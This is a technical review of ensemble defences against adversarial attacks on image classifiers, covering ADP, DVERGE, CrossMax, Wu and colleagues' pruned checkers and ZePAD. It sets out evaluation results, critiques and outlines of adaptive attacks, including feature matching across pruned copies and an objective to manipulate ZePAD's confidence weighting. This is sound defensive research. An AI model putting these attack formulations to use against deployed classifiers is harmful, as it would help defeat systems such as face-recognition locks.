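For each training image, ADP removes the true class from each member's list of probabilities and scales the remaining vector to length 1. The diversity is the square of the volume that these vectors span. For two members it is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 if the members favour the wrong classes in the same proportions and 1 if they favour entirely different ones. Training rewards the logarithm of this diversity, along with the entropy of the average prediction. The entropy reward stops the members from putting all their probability on the true class, which would leave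 none on the wrong classes to diversify.

ADP suits averaging better than voting. Suppose an altered image makes each of three members assign 40% probability to the true class and 50% to a different wrong class. Voting gives a wrong answer because all three members choose wrong classes. Averaging gives the right answer because the true class has 40% and no wrong class reaches 25%. If the attack pushes the true class much lower in every member, averaging also fails. ADP therefore seems better suited to stopping targeted attacks, which require the members to give the same wrong class, than untargeted ones. Pang and colleagues report that both kinds of attack transfer less between members.

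With three small ResNets on CIFAR-10, ADP lowered the ensemble's clean error rate from 6.78% to 6.56%, although each member became less accurate on its own. Training took about 10% longer. Under an untargeted attack with full access to the model and a perturbation limit of 0.01 (about 2.5/255), the ADP ensemble was 48.4% accurate, compared with 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble.

That attack ran for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues made each step three times as large, which cut ADP's accuracy from 48% to 26%. Taking 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack from different starting points lowered it to 7%. They then switched to a method that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves it back towards the original. After a few repetitions, this reduced accuracy to 0% with the same perturbation budget as the earlier attacks.

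Error-correcting codes make the members differ by training each one to answer a different yes-or-no question about the image, such as whether its class is in a randomly chosen group. Each class has its own row of correct answers, and the ensemble picks the class whose row is closest to the members' answers. If two classes' rows differ in D places, an attacker has to change at least half of those D answers to turn one class into the other. A targeted attacker may therefore have to change more answers than an untargeted one, who can choose whichever wrong class has the closest row.

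One ensemble based on error-correcting output codes had a reported accuracy of 57% on CIFAR-10 under attack with perturbations of about 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues found that its code took logarithms in a way that made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing those steps brought accuracy below 20%, and targeting each of the nine wrong classes five times brought it below 5%. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) improved the architecture and diversity of these ensembles and still found them more robust to adaptive attacks than ordinary ensembles. Adding adversarial training made them more robust again.

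Other methods make the members' gradients differ, so that the change that most harms one member has little effect on another. If two members' gradients are at right angles, a small step along one doesn't raise the other member's loss in the linear approximation. But gradients can change direction as the image changes, so the protection may not hold for larger changes. *TRS* (2021) therefore trains for smoothness as well as different gradients. Neither property rules out the joint attack, which can step in a direction between the two gradients.

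Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, argue that differing outputs or gradients are poor substitutes for differing vulnerabilities. Their method finds each member's vulnerabilities by running what is essentially a feature-matching attack on it. It takes a source image xₛ and an unrelated target image x, then changes the source slightly so that member i extracts the target's features:

minimise ‖fᵢ(z) − fᵢ(x)‖² with no pixel of z further than ε from xₛ

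Here fᵢ gives the features at a layer chosen at random for each pass through the data. The other members then learn to give z the source's label. A member can do this by relying on fragile features different from member i's, so it doesn't have to become robust itself. Yang and colleagues report that attacks then hardly transfer between members, with little loss of clean accuracy, and that adding members makes the ensemble more robust to attacks built on other models. Training takes about as much compute as adversarial training.

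This is one of the few diversity methods designed for attackers who lack the target model's weights, but it conflicts with frozen layers. If z matches the target input's features at a frozen layer that two members share, each member will give z the same label as the target input, however its later layers are trained. The developer would have to use different base models or retrain the shared layers. Yang and colleagues started from random weights and first trained the members normally, so they didn't test how much diversity would remain if the members started from public base models.

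The DVERGE paper doesn't claim that the method alone withstands an attacker with full access, and suggests adding adversarial training for that. An attacker with only the base models falls between full access and no access. How well DVERGE would work against this attacker depends on whether attacking all the base models together still finds the vulnerabilities of the retrained members.

### Combining the layers of one model

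Running several networks takes a lot of compute, so Fort and Lakshminarayanan built an ensemble from the layers of one. They fine-tuned a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet and added a linear classifier to each of its intermediate layers. They had found that when an image was altered to fool the final classifier of an ordinary fine-tuned model, classifiers on most of the earlier layers still identified its true class. They also replaced the input with a stack of four noisy copies at different resolutions.

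The ensemble combines its classifiers with a rule called CrossMax, because an average lets one member with an extreme score decide the result. Suppose two members score the true class 5 and the target class 0, while a third scores them 0 and 20. The average is 3.3 for the true class and 6.7 for the target, so the ensemble picks the target even though two of the three members score the true class higher. CrossMax subtracts each member's highest score from all its scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the members, and then takes the median for each class (or the third-highest score when combining layers). In the example, the medians are 0 for the true class and −5 for the target, so the ensemble picks the true class.

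Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed that an ensemble of three such models, without adversarial training, had about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255. A single model had 53% and 46%, but the ensemble takes three times the computing. The ensemble's accuracy on clean images was 90.2% and 67.7%.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the single-model version with the published code and tested it on 100 images from each dataset. In all the results under attack, any wrong answer counts as a failure.

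| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard set of attacks used in the original paper | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack built on a version that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Best result for each image from two adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

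Replacing CrossMax with a plain average while building the attack lowered accuracy by another 21.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.4 points on CIFAR-100. The resulting images also fooled the defence with CrossMax restored. Many images that seemed robust in the original tests therefore had adversarial versions within the same perturbation budget, and CrossMax had mostly made them harder to find.

The first version of this re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but its code had a mistake. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's output instead of the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the figures in the table come from their corrected attack.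 They now save the altered images and check them with a separate program, which would be sensible for anyone testing a defence.

Fort reports a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 layers. He also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, the audience mostly chose the same labels as the model, calling an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain. But he showed them only two images and gave them a short list of classes to choose from, so this is weak evidence about how many of the other successful attacks would mislead people.

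The attacker in these tests had the fine-tuned weights, so the results probably overstate the danger from someone who has only the base model. An attacker with only the base model would lack the new first layer, which the developer trains from random weights to accept the stacked copies. But if the developer kept the base model's layers frozen and only added classifiers to them, a feature-matching attack could target several layers at once by summing the distances, as it can with several base models. Matching the target at a middle layer would also match it at every layer above, so those layers' votes would match too.

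## Ensembles that check the fine-tuned model's answer

Extra models can also check an answer without voting on it. *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which the fine-tuned model predicts a class and five smaller models check it. The system rejects the input unless all five agree. But ZePAD, the 2026 defence with three networks, always gives an answer, with more weight on its most confident networks.

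### Five two-class checkers

Each checker can tell only two classes apart. The developer builds one for every pair of classes, which makes K(K − 1)/2 of them for K classes. The system then treats each input in three steps:

1. The fine-tuned model proposes a class, c.
2. The system picks five checkers at random from the K − 1 that have c as one of their two classes.
3. If all five answer c, the system returns c. If any of them picks its other class, the system rejects the input.

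Wu and colleagues tested this on 83 faces and 43 traffic signs, which take 3,403 and 903 checkers respectively. Each prediction still runs only six networks and, they report, takes two seconds. They also report that building the defence, which is done once, takes about 36 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 25 minutes for neuron-distance retraining. If the 36 minutes covered all 3,403 face checkers, each would have taken about 0.6 seconds to prune and retrain, so it probably covers far fewer.

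### Why pruning weakens the match

The checkers come from the same base model as the fine-tuned model, so feature matching would fool them too unless the developer changed the copied layers. Wu and colleagues change these layers by pruning. They run images of the two classes through the base model, measure how active each part of the network is, and remove the least active parts. They remove whole filters from convolutional layers and single connections from fully connected layers. They then fine-tune what is left, and repeat the pruning and retraining on the unfrozen layers to recover accuracy.

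Let T(x) be an image's features in the base model, Tₚ(x) its features in the pruned copy, and e(x) the difference between them. The mismatch between the altered image and the target image in the checker is

Tₚ(x′) − Tₚ(xₜ) = [T(x′) − T(xₜ)] + [e(x′) − e(xₜ)]

This has the same form as the equation for drift after fine-tuning, where a shift protected the model only if it differed between the two images. Pruning by activity should produce such a difference. The target image belongs to one of the checker's two classes, so it barely activates the removed neurons and e(xₜ) is small. The altered image started as a picture of something else, and may match the target's features partly by activating neurons that real pictures of the target barely activate. If so, removing those neurons changes the altered image's features much more.

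A test with checkers that cover more classes supports this. On faces, a two-class checker had 98.9% clean accuracy, and targeted attacks fooled it 9.0% of the time and untargeted attacks 13.0%. A checker for three randomly chosen people had 95.0% clean accuracy, and untargeted attacks fooled it 45.0% of the time. A checker for more classes needs more of the network, so the developer can prune less. Grouping three people who activate similar parts of the network lowered the success rate of untargeted attacks to 21.5%, still well above the 13.0% for two classes.

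### Why rejection suits untargeted attacks better than voting

Without rejection, a defence can reduce untargeted success only by restoring right answers. If the system rejects a share J of the altered images, then T + O + R + J = 1, and untargeted success is 1 − R − J.

The checkers work only by raising J. The system returns either the fine-tuned model's answer or nothing, so it can't return the right answer once an attack fools that model.

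Disagreement among the ensemble's members blocks an untargeted attack here, although it would help the attacker in a vote. All five checkers must accept the wrong class that the fine-tuned model proposed, so an attacker who would settle for any wrong answer has to get a particular one from the checkers.

Suppose an altered image always fools the first of three ordinary models. Each of the other two independently gives the same wrong answer as the first 5% of the time, a different wrong answer 55% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. A majority vote gives the right answer only 16% of the time. A system that requires all three models to agree accepts the wrong answer 0.25% of the time and otherwise rejects the image.

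Requiring all three models to agree means that fewer ordinary inputs get a correct answer. If each model is right on 98% of these inputs and their mistakes are independent, a majority is right 99.9% of the time, but all three are right only 94.1% of the time.

### The side-by-side comparison

Wu and colleagues also re-ran the two defences that Wang and colleagues tested in 2018. The table gives their results on faces, from the June 2020 version of the paper. The last column uses the break-even formula, counting a rejected attack as correct and a rejected ordinary image as a mistake.

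| Defence | Clean accuracy | Targeted success | Untargeted success | Break-even attack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 92.5% | 99.8% | – |
| Pixel dropout | 49.0% | 4.8% | 90.8% | 84.8% |
| Neuron distances | 95.1% | 20.6% | 79.0% | 12.8% |
| Five checkers | 91.6% | 6.1% | 8.5% | 6.8% |

The checkers are the only defence here that stops most untargeted attacks. The comparison favours them somewhat, because they only have to reject a wrong answer, while dropout and neuron-distance retraining have to produce the right label to count as successful. This hardly matters for a door lock, where rejecting an intruder is the right result.

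The dropout row differs a lot from the original 2018 experiment, where clean accuracy was 91.4%, targeted success 30.3% and untargeted success 92.47%. The most likely reason is that Wu and colleagues dropped more pixels. In the 2018 experiment, a higher dropout rate also lowered clean accuracy and targeted success while untargeted success stayed high. If so, they chose a poor setting, and dropout harms clean accuracy less than their table suggests. They also write that accuracy fell to 49% after the attacks, so there is some doubt about what they measured. The face datasets may differ slightly too. The 2018 experiment had 65 people after removing 18 whom the base model could already recognize, and adding them back gives 83.

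The neuron-distance figures are closer to the originals. Clean accuracy is almost the same (95.69% in 2018), while the success rate of untargeted attacks is about 12 points lower. Wu and colleagues found this defence hard to train with little data, because it retrains the whole model.

On traffic signs, untargeted attacks succeeded 40.9% of the time against dropout, about 63% against neuron distances and 8.1% against the checkers. The dropout figure breaks the usual pattern and disagrees with the 2018 work, which reported similar results for traffic signs and faces. One possible reason is that the traffic-sign model had only ten frozen layers, so the attack matched features less closely. This may have left more images near the boundary of their true class, where a random disturbance can restore the right answer. Signs' simple shapes may also survive missing pixels better than faces do. Neither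 explanation accounts for the disagreement with the 2018 work, so I'd be wary of relying on the dropout figure.

The journal version, *Defeating misclassification attacks against transfer learning* (2023), still claims in its abstract that five checkers stop over 90% of adversarial inputs and lower accuracy by less than 10%.

### What the checkers contribute

Most of the five checkers do not have the true class as an option. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of person A so that the fine-tuned model identifies it as person B. Only one of the 82 checkers for B compares B with A, and it has a 6.1% chance of being among the five. The others choose between B and a third person, neither of whom is in the original photograph.

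The face results suggest that the checkers' choices are close to guesses. About 6.6% of the targeted images that fooled the fine-tuned model also got past all five checkers (6.1% divided by 92.5%). If the checkers decide independently, each must accept the attacker's class about 58% of the time, since 0.58⁵ ≈ 6.6%. If each guessed at random and accepted it 50% of the time, 3.1% of these images would get through.

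The checkers are useful because they almost always accept a correct answer about an ordinary photograph, whereas coin flips would reject nearly every ordinary user. If five checkers, each 98.9% accurate, made independent mistakes, 94.6% of the fine-tuned model's correct answers would pass all five, for an overall clean accuracy of 92.8%. The measured clean accuracy is 91.6%.

The system doesn't consult all 82 because, although they would catch nearly every attack, clean accuracy would fall to about 40% on the same assumptions.

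### What rejection costs ordinary users

The fall from 98.1% to 91.6% means the system rejects at least 65 of every 1,000 ordinary face images that the fine-tuned model had classified correctly. If one input in a thousand is an attack, the system rejects at least 65 genuine users for each attacker, and a guard who investigated every rejection would soon stop taking them seriously.

The system draws new checkers for each attempt, so trying again would help many of these users, particularly if they take a new photograph. But an attacker can also try again, as with pixel dropout. After ten attempts, the success rate would be at most 47% for targeted attacks and 59% for untargeted ones. The developer could again make the random choice once and keep it secret, but an unlucky choice would then reject the same users every time.

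Rejecting an image is less useful when the system has to act. If a car's classifier rejects an altered stop sign, the car still has no signal to stop. For such cases, Wu and colleagues describe a version that tries to recover the true class. Every checker classifies the image, and the system outputs a class only if all K − 1 of that class's checkers choose it. They report that this version labelled about 91% of faces and 96% of traffic signs correctly.

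With 83 people, the method runs 3,403 networks on each image and requires 82 of them to agree. If each network is 98.9% accurate, all 82 could agree on most ordinary images only if their mistakes fell largely on the same images. Wu and colleagues also ran experiments with just five people and five signs, where only four networks need to agree, and the figures may come from a test of that size.

### An attacker who knows about the checkers

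Wu and colleagues claim that their defence remains robust when the attacker knows how it works. They assume that the proportion pruned from each layer stays secret, so the attacker can't build identical checkers. They also consider an attacker who has the pruned models, and argue that heavy pruning leaves few adversarial examples within the budget.

The paper's table doesn't support this for untargeted attacks. An attacker who knew about the defence succeeded in 26.2% of targeted attacks and 80.1% of untargeted ones. The paper describes these tests as attacks on a single checker, so the fairest comparison is with the ordinary attack on a two-class checker, which succeeded 9.0% and 13.0% of the time, respectively. Knowing about the defence roughly tripled targeted success and raised untargeted success about sixfold.

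They add that a random group of checkers would be harder to fool than one, which is true if the checkers fail on different images. Even if their failures are independent, an attack that fools each of five checkers 80.1% of the time fools all five 33% of the time, still about four times the 8.5% in the main comparison.

The failures are unlikely to be independent. All five checkers have the proposed class in common, so the pruning should spare the neurons that this class uses most. An attacker could exploit this by pruning the public base model with pictures of the target and of various other people, at several different ratios, and then matching features in all the copies at once:

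minimise ‖T(x′) − T(xₜ)‖ + Σᵣ ‖Tᵣ(x′) − Tᵣ(xₜ)‖ subject to d(x′, xₛ) < P

Here Tᵣ gives the features in the copy pruned at ratio r. The first term favours changes that fool the fine-tuned model, and the sum favours those that still work after pruning. The attacker doesn't need the developer's exact ratios, only copies similar enough for the attack to transfer. At each step, the attacker must compute one extra gradient per copy.

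In 2017, He et al. concluded that combining weak defences doesn't make a strong one. Wu et al. reply that this doesn't apply to their ensemble, because each checker is already a strong defence against attacks between its two classes. Their reply fits the results against the original attack, but is hard to reconcile with the 80.1% figure.

### ZePAD's weighting by confidence

ZePAD, by Lei and colleagues, combines two adversarially fine-tuned public base models with a third network trained only on clean local images. If mᵢ is the highest probability that network i gives to any class, its confidence score is

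cᵢ = mᵢ · e^(3(mᵢ − 0.5))

The system divides each score by the sum of the three and uses the results as weights when averaging the networks' probabilities. The score rises faster as mᵢ approaches 1. A network with 90% confidence scores 2.99, and one with 60% confidence scores 0.81.

The table shows average accuracy for eleven small base models trained on CIFAR-10. The attack is AdvEncoder's pattern, which can change each pixel by up to 10/255, and the baseline uses a single undefended base model.

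| New task | Clean, baseline | Clean, ZePAD | Attacked, baseline | Attacked, ZePAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 93.6% | 22.4% | 78.3% |
| STL10 | 82.6% | 82.5% | 52.0% | 73.1% |
| Animals | 88.5% | 98.1% | 54.2% | 88.5% |
| Traffic signs | 79.2% | 94.5% | 17.2% | 74.9% |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 63.1% | 73.4% | 33.2% | 62.5% |
| House numbers | 66.4% | 94.6% | 13.1% | 87.0% |

Unlike the checkers, ZePAD succeeds only if it returns the right label, so these are large gains against an attacker who accepts any wrong answer. The gains shrink as the perturbation budget grows. On CIFAR-10, ZePAD's average accuracy under attack across five base models fell from 79.46% at 10/255 to 57.75% at 16/255.

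Running three networks added about 30% to the prediction time on a fast graphics card and more than doubled the memory needed.

### Where the clean accuracy comes from

Lei and colleagues call the method "zero-sacrifice" because average clean accuracy hardly falls on any task and rises steeply on several. The adversarial training is unlikely to have caused the gain, which their tests suggest comes from the extra networks.

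One of these tests removed parts of ZePAD from a model that classifies animals. The single base model was 85.01% accurate on clean images, and the full system was 91.66% accurate. Three networks without any adversarial training reached 90.84%, which is most of the gain. Without the locally trained network, accuracy dropped to 84.51%, slightly below that of the single base model.

Much of the protection also comes from the extra networks. Without adversarial training, going from one network to three raised accuracy under attack from 35.46% to 59.40%. Adversarial training then raised it to 74.71%. The attacker had built the pattern on only one of the base models, and untargeted attacks are somewhat less effective against networks they weren't made for.

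The system also works better when it is tuned on the new task's own images. Lei and colleagues propose reusing one tuned system for several tasks, but this makes it considerably less robust. When they tuned it on CIFAR-10 and reused it for other tasks, accuracy under attack fell to 55.00% on traffic signs and 59.47% on house numbers. The average gain in clean accuracy also fell, from 15.34 to 4.12 points on traffic signs and from 28.19 to 10.72 on house numbers.

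A fairer baseline would also have more than one network. In a separate set of tests, Lei and colleagues name two base models for each result, and the baseline apparently combines both. ZePAD's clean accuracy in these tests was 1.94 points lower than the baseline's on CIFAR-10, 0.64 lower on STL10 and 0.48 lower on the 20 ImageNet classes, but higher on the other three tasks. On CIFAR-10, ZePAD raised accuracy under attack from 14.18% to 80.05%, so it would reduce total mistakes if attackers altered more than about 2.9% of inputs.

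The same problem affects the comparison with Gen-AF, the adversarial fine-tuning method described earlier. On STL10 with one ImageNet base model, ZePAD reached 82.07% clean accuracy and 73.26% under attack, while Gen-AF reached 68.69% and 62.28% with a single network. Lei and colleagues say that Gen-AF lowered clean accuracy from 81.99%, but their table lists only 66.14% for the undefended version of that model.

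When they used CLIP, a strong extra network, in the adversarially tuned part of the system, average clean accuracy on STL10 rose from 82.40% to 96.82%, and accuracy under attack rose from 56.51% to 92.11%. The baseline was still a small base model without CLIP, so the test can't separate the effect of the defence from that of using a much better model.

### Whether an attacker could manipulate the confidence

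ZePAD's weighting assumes that the clean-trained network becomes less confident when it is given an altered image. Lei and colleagues' proof of this assumes that each network has learned the correct probabilities for its own training distribution. Altered images lie outside the clean-trained network's distribution, so that assumption doesn't determine how confident the network will be on them. In Rezaei and Liu's work, a face classifier often gave over 99% confidence to images that looked nothing like faces.

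A confident mistake by one network can outweigh the other two. Suppose the clean-trained network is certain of a wrong class, while the two robust networks each give the true class probability m. Its score is then e^1.5, or 4.48. The true class wins only if

2m · m · e^(3(m − 0.5)) > 4.48

which requires m to be about 0.87 or more. In a plain average, anything above 0.5 would do. The confidence rule therefore makes this particular attack easier.

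The confidence rule improves only slightly on a plain average. On CIFAR-10, over five base models, it raised accuracy under attack from 75.84% to 77.74% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.69% to 93.56%. Weighting by entropy, which measures how widely a network spreads its probability over the classes, gave only 25.80% under attack. That may partly reflect how Lei and colleagues set up the weights, but it suggests that confidence is an unreliable guide to which network is right.

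They also tried to detect attacks by flagging an image if the robust networks' confidence exceeded the clean-trained network's by 0.1. Average detection accuracy ranged from 63.91% on house numbers to 82.52% on CIFAR-10, so a system that rejected inputs on this basis would make many mistakes.

With stand-ins for all three networks, an adaptive attacker could try to make the clean-trained one confidently wrong and the robust ones unsure:

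maximise log p₃(c | x′) − β · (m₁ + m₂) within the perturbation budget

where p₃ is the probability that the stand-in for the clean-trained network gives to a wrong class c, m₁ and m₂ are the highest probabilities from the two robust stand-ins, and β sets the balance between the two aims.

In the closest test that Lei and colleagues ran, which they call "white-box", the attacker knows both public base models but still doesn't have the locally trained network, and the attack doesn't target the confidence rule. Average accuracy under attack was higher than in the main experiments on four of the six tasks, including 80.73% against 74.93% on traffic signs. The two sets of tests use different combinations of base models, so they aren't strictly comparable, but an attacker with more knowledge shouldn't do worse, so the attack probably made little use of the extra knowledge.

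In ZePAD, as in Gen-AF, the developer creates the adversarial training images once, before fine-tuning. ZePAD's robust networks may therefore also be vulnerable to attacks built on a copy of the defended model, as were the speech models that Nafez and colleagues trained only on base-model examples. An attacker can copy the robust networks more easily than the local network because they start from public weights.
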